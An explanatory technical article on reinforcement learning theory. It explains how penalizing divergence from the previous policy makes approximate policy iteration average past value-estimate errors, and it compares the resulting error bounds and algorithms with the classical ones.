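# Error averaging in KL-regularized approximate policy iteration

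## How does approximate policy iteration work, and how do value errors harm it?

Approximate policy iteration is a basic method in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to make decisions from numerical rewards. The program estimates how much reward each available choice will eventually bring, shifts its decision rule towards the choices with the highest estimates, and repeats both steps for many rounds. The estimates are never exact because they come from limited data and from models that cannot represent every value. The KL-regularized version penalizes each update for moving away from the previous decision rule. This makes the rule depend on the sum of all past estimates, so errors that are independent from round to round partly cancel. Without the penalty, errors do not cancel in this way. Theorists measure the penalty's effect against error bounds for the unpenalized method,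 most of which date from the 1990s.

### States, actions and values

The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. At each step the process is in some state $s$. The decision-maker takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the process moves to a new state $s'$ with a probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. These weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, called the horizon, which is effectively the number of steps over which future reward counts. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the horizon is 100 steps, so a policy that earns at most 1 per step is worth at most 100.

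The value function of a policy is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(S_t,A_t)\,\Big|\,S_0=s, A_0=a\Big].$$

The value of a state, $v_\pi(s)$, is the average of $q_\pi(s,a)$ over the actions that $\pi$ takes there. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and $q_*$ and $v_*$ denote its values.

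To compute values, one uses the Bellman operator, which turns any guess $q$ into a new guess: the immediate reward plus the discounted old guess at the next step,

$$(T_\pi q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\, q(s',a').$$

The true value function $q_\pi$ is the only function that this operation leaves unchanged. Most of the theory relies on a known property, restated in *Dynamic Policy Programming* (Azar, Gómez and Kappen, 2010): $\|T_\pi q - T_\pi q'\| \le \gamma \|q-q'\|$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the max norm, the largest absolute entry over all states and actions. Each application of $T_\pi$ shrinks the gap between two guesses by at least the factor $\gamma$, so repeated application converges to $q_\pi$ from any starting guess. A second operator, $T$, takes the best next action instead of averaging over the policy's actions, and applying it repeatedly converges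 to $q_*$ in the same way.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}$ measures how far a policy $\pi$ is from a reference policy $\mu$ in state $s$. The entropy $\mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\ln\pi(a|s)$ measures how spread out the policy's choices are. If a policy moves from a 50/50 choice between two actions to 90/10, its KL divergence from the old policy is 0.37 and its entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33. The classical methods use neither quantity. With a previous-policy penalty, the update maximises the value minus a multiple of the KL divergence, with the previous policy as $\mu$. The new policy then has a simple closed form.

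### From value iteration to policy iteration

The classical methods alternate two operations, and Vieillard, Scherrer and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, write them as one scheme with a free parameter $m$:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \text{greedy}(q_k), \qquad q_{k+1} = (T_{\pi_{k+1}})^m q_k + \epsilon_{k+1}.$$

Here $q_k$ is the value estimate in round $k$. The greedy policy picks the action with the highest estimate in every state. The program then applies the new policy's Bellman operator $m$ times to the old estimate. Setting $m=1$ gives value iteration, which looks ahead one step and then updates the policy. Setting $m=\infty$ gives policy iteration, which computes each policy's full value before changing the policy. Intermediate values of $m$ give modified policy iteration. DQN (deep Q-network) uses $m=1$, and methods that add up several steps of observed reward before using the value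 estimate correspond to larger $m$.

The evaluation error $\epsilon_k$ is the difference between the estimate from round $k$ and what exact computation would have given. *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, Gabillon and colleagues, 2012) splits it into a part due to the limited range of functions the value model can represent and a part due to the finite number of samples.

A different error arises when the policy is itself a fitted model, for example a classifier trained to reproduce the greedy choice. The policy-fitting error $\delta_k$ is the difference in log-probability between the policy that the update formula prescribes and the fitted policy. This measure does not work for a purely greedy update, because the prescribed policy gives most actions probability zero and the logarithm of zero is infinite. Scherrer and colleagues therefore measure the error in units of value.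 Their $\epsilon'_k$ is the most value that the fitted policy can lose relative to the greedy policy in a one-step lookahead.

The worst-case loss is the same for every $m$, but the choice of $m$ affects the proof. A round of value iteration ($m=1$) is a contraction, like the Bellman operator, but a round with $m>1$ is not a contraction in any norm. Scherrer and colleagues prove this with a two-state example in which two value estimates differ by an arbitrarily small amount. The two estimates lead to opposite greedy policies, so the next estimates are far apart.

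### Language models as decision problems

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models after their initial training on text, and they commonly fit that training into the framework in one of two ways.

In one view, the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action. *RAPID* (2025), a method for training small language models, describes the problem this way and calls it a one-step decision process, or contextual bandit. There is no next state, so the discount factor has no role and the value of a response is its reward. If every estimated reward is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward, the response with the highest estimate has a true reward at most $2\epsilon$ below the best available.

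In the other formulation, each token (a word or a piece of a word) is an action. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, define the state as the prompt plus all tokens generated so far. Each action appends its token to the state, so transitions are deterministic, and the reward is zero until the token that ends the response. They do not discount future reward ($\gamma=1$), so the effective horizon is the length of the response, which *Stratagem* (2026) puts at thousands of tokens in multi-turn reasoning tasks. *Stratagem* instead treats each turn of an interaction as an action. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SeeUPO*, note that a multi-turn task in this form is again an ordinary Markov decision process, whose state transitions come from the environment.

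Rewards and value estimates come from three components. A reward model is a network trained on human preference judgments to score a complete response. A verifier checks the response for correctness, often with a yes-or-no result; in *RAPID*, the reward can simply be whether the final answer to a math problem is right. A critic is a learned value function, a network that predicts future reward from an unfinished response.

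Many training methods don't use a critic. Han and Hu point to the difficulty of learning values for unfinished responses, and Hu and colleagues to the extra computation a second network requires. These methods sample a group of responses to the same prompt and subtract the group's mean reward from each response's reward. If one response in four is correct and receives a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, its estimate is +0.75 and theirs are −0.25. At the token level, every token is assigned the estimate for its whole response. Mistakes by a reward model or verifier change the reward, whereas critic mistakes and small groups distort the estimate of how much reward a choice will bring. All of these count as evaluation error relative to the reward the developers want.

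### The classical error bounds

Without any penalty, value iteration and policy iteration share one asymptotic bound, which Azar and colleagues restate. Let $\epsilon_\infty$ be the limiting size of the errors, meaning the level that $\|\epsilon_k\|$ eventually stays below, up to an arbitrarily small margin. Then

$$\text{asymptotic loss} \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_\infty.$$

The left side is the most that one can lose, after very many rounds, by following the current policy instead of the optimal one. The right side is the limiting size of the errors times a factor that grows with the square of the horizon. Vieillard and colleagues also give the version for value iteration after a finite number of rounds:

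$$\|q_* - q_{\pi_k}\| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big((1-\gamma)\sum_{j=1}^{k}\gamma^{k-j}\|\epsilon_j\|\Big) + \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\gamma^k v_{\max}.$$

The last term, where $v_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, comes from the arbitrary starting guess and decays geometrically. The bracket is a discounted sum of error norms that gives recent rounds the most weight. At $\gamma=0.99$, an error loses half its weight in about 69 rounds. If all errors have the same size, the bracket approaches that size. This is an error floor, a part of the bound that further rounds cannot shrink.

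When the policy is fitted as well, a second error enters. Scherrer and colleagues prove, for every $m$, that the asymptotic loss is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma \sup_j\|\epsilon_j\| + \sup_j\|\epsilon'_j\|}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

so policy-fitting error costs about half as much per unit as evaluation error, with the same squared horizon.

These factors are very large for ordinary values of $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor is $1.98/0.0001 = 19{,}800$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 100. With an evaluation error of 0.01, one ten-thousandth of that range, the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 198, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 100.

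| Discount factor | Horizon | Factor $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ | Error at which the bound becomes empty (rewards from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 180 | 0.056 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 19,800 | 0.0051 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,998,000 | 0.0005 |

The bound is even less useful for token-by-token generation. The theorem requires $\gamma<1$, but a task of $T$ steps behaves roughly like one with horizon $1/(1-\gamma)=T$, so a response of 1,000 tokens corresponds to the last row. Its total reward is at most 1, not 1,000, because the reward comes only at the end. The bound is therefore informative only for errors below about $5\times10^{-7}$.

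The bound describes the worst case. Murthy, Moharrami and Srikant (2023), in *Performance Bounds for Policy-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, observe that approximate policy iteration does much better in practice than the bound suggests. They study the average reward per step. Dividing the classical bound by the horizon adapts it to this setting, but one factor of the horizon remains, so the bound goes to infinity as $\gamma$ approaches 1. They prove a bound that stays finite for processes in which every policy can eventually reach every state from every other. Token generation does not meet that condition, since a response never returns to an earlier prefix.

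Max-norm bounds are also hard to apply because they require small errors for every state and action, while fitting a model to data controls only the average error over the sampled states. Bounds based on average errors exist, but Scherrer (2013), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, stresses that they include an extra constant, which measures how strongly some sequence of policies could concentrate the process on rarely sampled states. This constant can be infinite when transitions are deterministic. In token generation it is finite but enormous. For a given number of tokens, it is at least the number of possible continuations of that length, because for any continuation of a prompt, some policy generates it with certainty.

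### Where the two horizon factors come from

In value iteration, one factor of the horizon comes from errors that pile up in the estimate and the other from acting on that estimate. The argument is shortest with state values. Each round shrinks the old distance from the optimal values by $\gamma$ and adds a new error of size at most $\epsilon$:

$$\|v_*-v_k\| \le \gamma\|v_*-v_{k-1}\| + \epsilon.$$

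Over many rounds, the errors can add up to $\epsilon(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With an error of $\epsilon = 0.01$ per round and $\gamma=0.99$, the estimate can be off by as much as 1.

Singh and Yee proved in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that a policy acting greedily on an estimate that is off by at most $\alpha$ loses at most $2\gamma\alpha/(1-\gamma)$. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* contain a three-line proof. Let $L$ be the largest loss in any state. The estimate may undervalue the state that the best action leads to and overvalue the state that the chosen action leads to, and each error can increase the loss by as much as $\gamma\alpha$. The policy can make the same kind of mistake again from the next state onwards, which adds at most $\gamma L$. Hence $L \le 2\gamma\alpha + \gamma L$, and solving for $L$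 gives the result. As Singh and Yee put it, a greedy policy thus does no worse than one that loses about twice the approximation error at every step. Substituting $\alpha=\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ gives a bound of $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

Policy iteration leads to the same product for a different reason. It estimates the value of the current policy afresh in each round, so errors do not accumulate in the estimate. But a greedy step on an estimate with error $\epsilon$ can make the policy worse by as much as $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Each round removes only a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the remaining distance to the optimum, so these losses can accumulate over the rounds to as much as $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

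*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) shows that the square in the bound is necessary, because value iteration attains the bound in an example already known to be the worst case for policy iteration. The states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state 1 the decision-maker stays put and receives zero reward. In any higher state $i$ the decision-maker can move down to $i-1$ with zero reward, or stay with reward $-2\epsilon(\gamma-\gamma^i)/(1-\gamma)$. Moving down is always optimal, so all optimal values are zero. In round $k$ the evaluation error is $-\epsilon$ in state $k$, $+\epsilon$ in state $k+1$, and zero elsewhere.

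The errors move up the staircase at the same speed as value iteration passes values upward, so each new error adds to the earlier ones. After many rounds, with $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the estimate is close to −1 in state $k$ and close to +1 in state $k+1$. Moving down from state $k+1$ then has the same estimated value as staying there and taking a penalty of 1.98. If the greedy step breaks the tie in favor of staying, the policy takes that penalty at every step forever, for a total loss of 198. Lesner and Scherrer (2013), in *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies*, extended the example to every $m$.

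In this example, every state from 2 to $k$ receives an error of $+\epsilon$ in one round and $-\epsilon$ in the next, so after $k$ rounds the errors sum to zero in all but two states, and their average is at most $\epsilon/k$ in magnitude in every state. The worst case of the classical bound occurs here even though the average error goes to zero as $k$ grows.

### Non-stationary policies

One way to remove a factor of the horizon leaves the errors as they are and changes the policy that the program finally uses. A stationary policy applies the same rule at every step. Scherrer and Lesner store the last $m$ policies (a number unrelated to the $m$ of the scheme above) and cycle through them, newest first: $\pi_k$ chooses the first action, $\pi_{k-1}$ the second, and so on. The asymptotic loss then falls to at most

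$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^m)}\,\epsilon,$$

which approaches $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ as $m$ grows. At $\gamma=0.99$, a cycle of 100 policies brings the factor down from 19,800 to about 312, and an endless one brings it to 198.

The cycling policy does better because it matches the value estimate. Value iteration builds $v_k$ by applying the operators of $\pi_1$, $\pi_2$ and so on up to $\pi_k$ in turn. Apart from errors, $v_k$ is therefore the value of following $\pi_k$ for one step, then $\pi_{k-1}$, then $\pi_{k-2}$, and so on. It can be a much poorer estimate of the value of following $\pi_k$ forever. On the staircase, the cycling policy makes the bad choice to stay only once, for a penalty of 1.98. At the next step it follows the previous round's policy, which moves down from this state.

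Non-stationary policies take more memory, since a horizon of 100 steps requires storing about 100 policies. Policy iteration must also evaluate the cycling policy in each round, and in the variant that cycles through every policy since the start, the values are not guaranteed to improve steadily even without errors. According to Vieillard and colleagues, non-stationary policies have never led to a practical algorithm with deep neural networks. Non-stationary policies also don't change the error term, so the bound still depends on the size of individual errors.

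### Why zero-mean errors do not vanish

Much of the error in practice is sampling noise, which is drawn anew in each round with mean zero, so its average shrinks towards zero over many rounds. Azar and colleagues pointed out that the classical bounds are poorly matched to this kind of error. When estimates come from random sampling, the largest single error can be big and hard to control even though the average error is small.

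Part of the problem is that the bound takes the norm of each error before adding, so errors of opposite sign cannot cancel. If the error in some state alternates between +1 and −1 from one iteration to the next, the average error is close to zero, but every norm is 1 and so is their weighted average.

The greedy step compares actions using only the latest estimate, so the algorithm discards information that could cancel the noise. A sharper proof would not change this. Take a process with a single state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0.9 per step. In every round, the estimate for each action is its reward, plus a future term that is the same for both, plus noise. The future term contains all the earlier errors, and it drops out of the comparison. If the noise is Gaussian and independent for each action and round, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the worse action looks better in 24%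 of rounds. The probability of this mistake is the same in every round, and the same for value iteration and policy iteration. At $\gamma=0.99$, each mistake yields a policy with a value of 90 instead of 100.

Storing old policies does not remove the loss either. About a quarter of the stored policies are wrong, so a long cycle of them loses about 2.4 in every round, whereas the latest policy alone loses either nothing or 10. Vieillard and colleagues conclude that unpenalised value iteration does not converge to the optimal policy when the errors have mean zero given everything that came before. Yet the run as a whole contains enough information to choose correctly. A program that compared the two actions by the average of their last 100 estimates would pick the wrong one less than once in a billion rounds.

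## Why does a penalty on leaving the previous policy average past value estimates?

A program can act on the average of all its past value estimates without storing them if it keeps its latest policy and penalises each update for moving away from that policy. Each penalised update adds the newest value estimate to the logarithm of the old policy, so after many rounds the policy's logarithm contains the sum of all the estimates.

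### One update in closed form

In round $k$ the program has a policy $\pi_k$ and a value estimate $q_k$. In each state, the new policy is the one that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,q_k(s,a) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k).$$

The first term is the expected estimate, which is largest when the action with the highest estimate has all the probability. The second is the previous-policy penalty, with strength $\lambda$. To find the maximum, write out the KL divergence and collect both terms in one sum (leaving out the state):

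$$-\lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\Big[\ln\pi(a) - \ln\big(\pi_k(a)\,e^{q_k(a)/\lambda}\big)\Big].$$

This is almost $-\lambda$ times another KL divergence, but the numbers $\pi_k(a)e^{q_k(a)/\lambda}$ do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum $Z_k$ turns them into a policy, $\pi_{k+1}$, and the objective becomes

$$\lambda\ln Z_k - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{k+1}).$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. The maximum is therefore at

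$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s) = \frac{\pi_k(a|s)\,e^{q_k(s,a)/\lambda}}{Z_k(s)}.$$

The update multiplies each old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the estimate, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the old policy chooses 50/50 between two actions with estimates 1 and 0. The first action's probability rises to 73% with $\lambda=1$ and to 52.5% with $\lambda=10$. A greedy update would raise it to 100%.

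The effect is easier to follow in the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities:

$$\ln\frac{\pi_{k+1}(a)}{\pi_{k+1}(b)} = \ln\frac{\pi_k(a)}{\pi_k(b)} + \frac{q_k(a)-q_k(b)}{\lambda}.$$

### From one update to the sum of all estimates

The old policy came from the same kind of update, so one can substitute the formula into itself, round by round, back to the start. If the first policy $\pi_0$ is uniform, this gives

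$$\pi_{k+1} \;\propto\; \pi_k\,e^{q_k/\lambda} \;\propto\; \pi_{k-1}\,e^{(q_k+q_{k-1})/\lambda} \;\propto\;\cdots\;\propto\; \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{j=0}^{k} q_j\Big),$$

where $\propto$ means "equal after rescaling the probabilities in each state to add up to 1". A policy proportional to the exponential of some scores is called a softmax of those scores. Let $h_k = \frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{j=0}^k q_j$ be the average of the estimates so far. The same policy is then

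$$\pi_{k+1} \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\frac{h_k}{\lambda/(k+1)}\Big),$$

a softmax of the average at temperature $\lambda/(k+1)$. The temperature is the number that divides the scores: at a high temperature the policy is nearly uniform, and as the temperature approaches zero the policy becomes greedy. Here the temperature falls as the rounds go on, although $\lambda$ stays the same.

Each estimate includes its evaluation error $\epsilon_j$, so the exponent includes the sum of these errors. Fresh errors, which have mean zero and are new in every round, partly cancel in the sum, while persistent errors, which recur in the same direction, add up.

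Vieillard and colleagues point out that the formula holds however the program obtains its estimates. But it requires an exact update in every round and a constant $\lambda$. The uniform start matters less, because any other start adds one fixed term to the log-odds, which the growing sum eventually outweighs. The sum mixes values of different policies. The early estimates describe the poor policies of the early rounds, and they make up a smaller share of the average only as new rounds come in.

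### A two-action example

Suppose the program faces a single decision between two actions whose true values differ by 0.1. In every round it gets a new estimate for each action, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The difference between the two estimates has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1.41, about 14 times the mean. A greedy step on the latest estimates therefore picks the worse action 47% of the time, and this rate is the same in round 1,000 as in round 1.

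With a penalty of strength $\lambda=10$, each round adds a tenth of the estimated difference to the log-odds. After $n$ rounds the log-odds in favour of the better action have mean $n/100$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2n}/10$.

| Rounds | Chance that the average ranks the actions wrongly | Log-odds: mean | Log-odds: standard deviation | Probability of the better action at the mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
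| 1 | 47% | 0.01 | 0.14 | 50% |
| 100 | 24% | 1 | 1.4 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 10 | 4.5 | 99.995% |

The mean grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the spread grows only with the square root of that number, so the mean eventually exceeds the spread. Averaged over many runs, the policy still takes the worse action about 32% of the time after 100 rounds, but only about 2% of the time after 1,000 rounds.

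The value of $\lambda$ does not affect the ranking, because it divides the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds by the same factor. It controls how early the policy puts most of its probability on one action. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the probabilities closer to equal until the average is more reliable. With $\lambda=1$, the log-odds after 100 rounds have mean 10 and standard deviation 14, and in 19% of runs the policy gives the worse action more than 90% of the probability. With $\lambda=10$, this happens in 1.2% of runs.

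The policy contains the sum of the estimates, not their average, and the sum keeps growing even if the average is wrong. Suppose the estimate for the worse action is too high by 0.2 in every round. The estimated difference is then −0.1 on average, and after 1,000 rounds the mean log-odds are −10, which corresponds to a probability of 99.995% for the worse action. A probability close to 1 therefore shows that the sum has kept the same sign for many rounds, which is weaker evidence for the action than it looks.

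Noise alone produces strong preferences. If the two actions are equally good, the log-odds after 1,000 rounds have mean zero but a standard deviation of 4.5, and in 62% of runs one action has a probability above 90%. This does no harm while the actions are equally good, but it makes the policy slow to change if their values later do.

The example is favourable in that both actions get a new estimate in every round. A program that learns only from the actions it takes rarely gets new estimates for a low-probability action, so an early mistake can last much longer.

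### Mirror descent and dual averaging

The step-by-step update and the softmax of a sum correspond to two standard methods in optimisation. The first is mirror descent, in which each step maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty on distance from the current point. Here the objective is the expected estimate, its gradient with respect to the action probabilities is $q_k$, and the distance is the KL divergence. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that such a step also maximises the KL-penalised objective of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method for training neural-network policies.

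Dual averaging keeps a running total of all past gradients and solves a single regularised problem with that total. The textbook *Convex Optimization* (2014) defines its iterate, for a cost to be minimised, as

$$x_t = \arg\min_x\; \eta\sum_{s=1}^{t-1} g_s^\top x + \Phi(x),$$

where the $g_s$ are the gradients, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\Phi$ is the regulariser. If the gradients are the value estimates with the sign reversed, $\eta$ is $1/\lambda$ and $\Phi$ is the negative entropy, the solution is the softmax of the summed estimates. The book also calls the method "lazy mirror descent", because it adds up gradients and computes an actual point only when someone needs one.

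The two methods agree here because mirror descent loses no information when it turns its scores into a policy. Rescaling shifts the log-probabilities of all actions in a state by the same amount, and a softmax is unaffected by a common shift. A penalty on squared distance would lose information. With two actions, it moves the first action's probability by an amount proportional to the estimated difference in their values, until the probability reaches 1. Further evidence for that action then has no effect, and the next contrary estimate lowers the probability immediately, even though a running total would still contain the surplus evidence. Under a KL penalty, the log-odds have no upper limit, so the policy always contains the full sum.

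The agreement between mirror descent and dual averaging also requires a constant penalty. If the strength is $\lambda_j$ in round $j$, mirror descent gives a softmax of $\sum_j q_j/\lambda_j$, so each estimate keeps the weight $1/\lambda_j$ from its own round. Dual averaging divides the whole sum by the current strength, so all estimates count equally. If $\lambda_j$ grows like $\sqrt{j}$, which matches a common schedule for decreasing the learning rate, mirror descent gives the first estimate ten times the weight of the hundredth.

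Fang, Harvey and colleagues (2020), in *Online Mirror Descent and Dual Averaging*, compare mirror descent and dual averaging by their regret, the total shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight. With a fixed learning rate, the guarantees are very similar and sometimes identical. With a changing rate, the regret of mirror descent can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so that the average shortfall per round does not shrink to zero, while dual averaging avoids this. A modification called stabilization gives mirror descent the same guarantees as dual averaging in many applications.

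The equivalence between the mirror descent and dual averaging forms also fails at $\lambda=0$. Suppose action $a$ leads by 1 in the first round's estimates and trails by 0.5 in the second's. For any positive $\lambda$, both forms give log-odds of $0.5/\lambda$ in favour of $a$, which is 50 at $\lambda=0.01$. At $\lambda=0$, the mirror descent form becomes ordinary value iteration, which is greedy on the latest estimate and picks the other action. The dual averaging form becomes greedy on the average of the estimates and still picks $a$, so a method can average past estimates with no visible penalty.

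### The same averaging under other names

Several reinforcement learning algorithms contain this average, although their designers often started from other ideas. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) studied such algorithms as forms of mirror descent and dual averaging. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin then put many of them into one framework of penalised policy iteration in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, but their error bounds were no better than the classical ones. Working with Vieillard and others, the same three researchers later unrolled the update and used the resulting average to prove a stronger bound.

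They sort the algorithms partly by whether the penalty also enters the value estimate. If it does, the algorithm subtracts $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\|\pi_k)$ from the value of the next state whenever it uses that value in an estimate. Their theory requires this, but many practical algorithms leave it out. The table lists the algorithms that average past value estimates.

| Algorithm | Where the average appears | Difference from the exact KL-penalised update | Penalty in the value estimate? |
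|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Policy Programming | Softmax of accumulated action preferences | Slightly different next-state value; errors enter the preferences | Yes |
| Speedy Q-learning | The value estimate is itself the average | Limit of $\lambda\to0$ | Yes, in the limit |
| Politex | Softmax of the sum of estimates | Designed for average reward per step | No |
| Momentum value iteration | Greedy policy on the average | Limit of $\lambda\to0$ | No |
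| Conservative Value Iteration | Softmax of a sum in which old estimates fade | Adds an entropy bonus | Yes |
| Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) | Implicit in the previous policy | Limit on the KL divergence, in the opposite direction | No |
| Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimization (MPO) | Implicit in the previous policy | Adjusts $\lambda$ during training; adds a second KL limit | No |

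Algorithms with only an entropy bonus, such as soft Q-learning, are not on this list because their policy is a softmax of the latest value estimate alone.

In Dynamic Policy Programming the sum is in plain view. Azar and colleagues assign each action a preference $\Psi_k$ and update it by

$$\Psi_{k+1}(s,a) = \Psi_k(s,a) + r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\bar\Psi_k(s') - \bar\Psi_k(s),$$

where $\bar\Psi_k(s)$ is the average preference in state $s$ under the current policy. The old preference stays in the sum at full weight, and the policy is a softmax of $\Psi_k/\lambda$. Azar and colleagues prove that, without errors and with a single optimal policy, the preference for the optimal action converges to its value while all others fall to minus infinity. Vieillard and colleagues regard this as a practical drawback, since such preferences are harder for a model to fit than ordinary values.

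Kozuno, Uchibe and Doya (2017) work out how fast the preferences separate in a close variant in *Unifying Value Iteration, Advantage Learning, and Dynamic Policy Programming*. Without errors, the gap between two actions' preferences eventually grows each round by the difference in their optimal values, just as the mean log-odds grow steadily in the two-action example. They also multiply the term $\Psi_k-\bar\Psi_k$ by a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 0 gives a form of value iteration, and a factor of 1 gives Dynamic Policy Programming. Adding an entropy bonus gives a factor in between, and the resulting update rule is that of Conservative Value Iteration.

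Speedy Q-learning has neither an explicit policy nor a KL term. Azar, Munos and colleagues, in *Speedy Q-Learning*, wanted to speed up Q-learning, a classical method that learns optimal values from sampled transitions and is slow when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Their update uses the last two estimates:

$$Q_{k+1} = Q_k + \alpha_k\big(T_kQ_{k-1}-Q_k\big) + (1-\alpha_k)\big(T_kQ_k-T_kQ_{k-1}\big), \qquad \alpha_k=\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

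Here $T_k$ is the operator $T$ with a sampled next state in place of the expectation. Standard Q-learning uses the small step $\alpha_k$ for both brackets. The second bracket shrinks as the estimates settle, so it can safely take a larger step. With that larger step, the sampling errors enter each new estimate only as their average over the rounds. Vieillard and colleagues later showed that the update is exactly the recursion for the average $h_k$ in the limit $\lambda\to0$.

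Politex comes from the theory of prediction with expert advice, in which a forecaster repeatedly chooses among experts, giving each a weight that falls exponentially with its total past loss. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2019), in *POLITEX*, run such a forecaster in every state, with the actions as experts and the estimated costs as losses. The resulting policy is a softmax of the negative sum of all past cost estimates. They expected the averaging to reduce noise, so that the algorithm could use rougher estimates and change its policy sooner. *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) identifies the method as exact mirror descent on the estimated values and bases a tighter analysis on the error in the running average of those values.

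Storing the sum is easy when the value model is linear, because the program can add the weight vectors. This doesn't work for neural networks, so Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues suggest either keeping only the most recent networks or fitting each new policy to the previous policy multiplied by the exponential factor. The second option is the step-by-step form again, which is why they describe MPO as a special case of Politex.

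TRPO and MPO match the formula only loosely. TRPO limits the KL divergence instead of penalizing it, which is equivalent to using a different $\lambda$ in every round and so gives a weighted sum of estimates. It also measures $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi)$ instead of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)$. The best policy is then proportional to $\pi_k(a)/(c-q_k(a))$ for some constant $c$, which is close to the exponential formula only while the differences between estimates are small compared with $\lambda$. MPO computes the exponential formula, but it adjusts $\lambda$ during training and then fits a network to the result under another KL limit.

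*Policy as Data* (Peng, Gordon and Brantley, 2026) keeps the sum as data. The method stores sampled states and actions, each with an estimate of the action's advantage, which is its value minus the average value in that state. Subtracting the state's average leaves the differences between actions unchanged. One network learns to predict the stored advantages by least squares. When the data contain several values for the same state and action, the best least-squares prediction is their mean, so fitting the network averages them. The policy is then a softmax of the network's output, or a Gaussian for continuous actions.

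An old label in the store counts as much as a new one, but the store holds more labels for states that a past policy visited often. The program also discards the oldest rounds, because keeping many rounds reduces noise but includes outdated advantages. The method outperformed PPO on six of eight simulated control tasks and eight of twelve Atari games, although Peng and colleagues do not claim that dual averaging generally converges faster than mirror descent.

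## How strong is the guarantee, and how many samples does it save?

When approximate value iteration penalizes KL divergence from the previous policy, its loss depends on the average of the evaluation errors and grows in proportion to the horizon rather than the horizon squared. If the errors are independent from round to round, their average shrinks towards zero and the policy converges to the optimal one. Theorists reached this result in stages between 2010 and 2020. Later work used it to derive sample counts that match the known minimum up to constants and logarithmic factors.

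### The first bounds

Dynamic Policy Programming came first. Let $\bar\epsilon$ be the limiting size of the average error, meaning the level that $\|\frac1k\sum_j\epsilon_j\|$ eventually stays below. Azar and colleagues proved that

$$\text{asymptotic loss} \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar\epsilon.$$

This bound has the same factor as the classical one, including the squared horizon, but it averages the errors before taking the norm, so errors of opposite sign can cancel. If the errors are independent with mean zero and have size at most $U$, this bound goes to zero, while the classical one can stay as high as $2\gamma U/(1-\gamma)^2$. Here $\epsilon_j$ is an error in the accumulated preferences rather than in a value estimate.

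Even without errors, the guarantee takes many rounds to become useful. After $k$ rounds the loss is at most $2\gamma(4v_{\max}+\lambda\ln|\mathcal A|)/\big((1-\gamma)^2(k+1)\big)$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. Since $v_{\max}$ is proportional to the horizon, this bound grows with the cube of the horizon.

Azar and colleagues also proved that a version with one sampled next state per update converges to the optimal policy with probability 1. This version has no learning rate to tune. They tested it in the limit $\lambda\to0$ on three problems with about 2,500 states each, at $\gamma=0.995$. Its average losses were 0.05, 0.20 and 0.32, compared with 4.08, 18.18 and 1.46 for Q-learning with the best of three learning-rate schedules. Value iteration on a model estimated from the samples had losses of 16.60, 69.33 and 5.67. Every method had only 30 or 60 seconds of computing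 time, and the model-based method reuses all its samples in every round, so its losses probably reflect slow computation more than noise.

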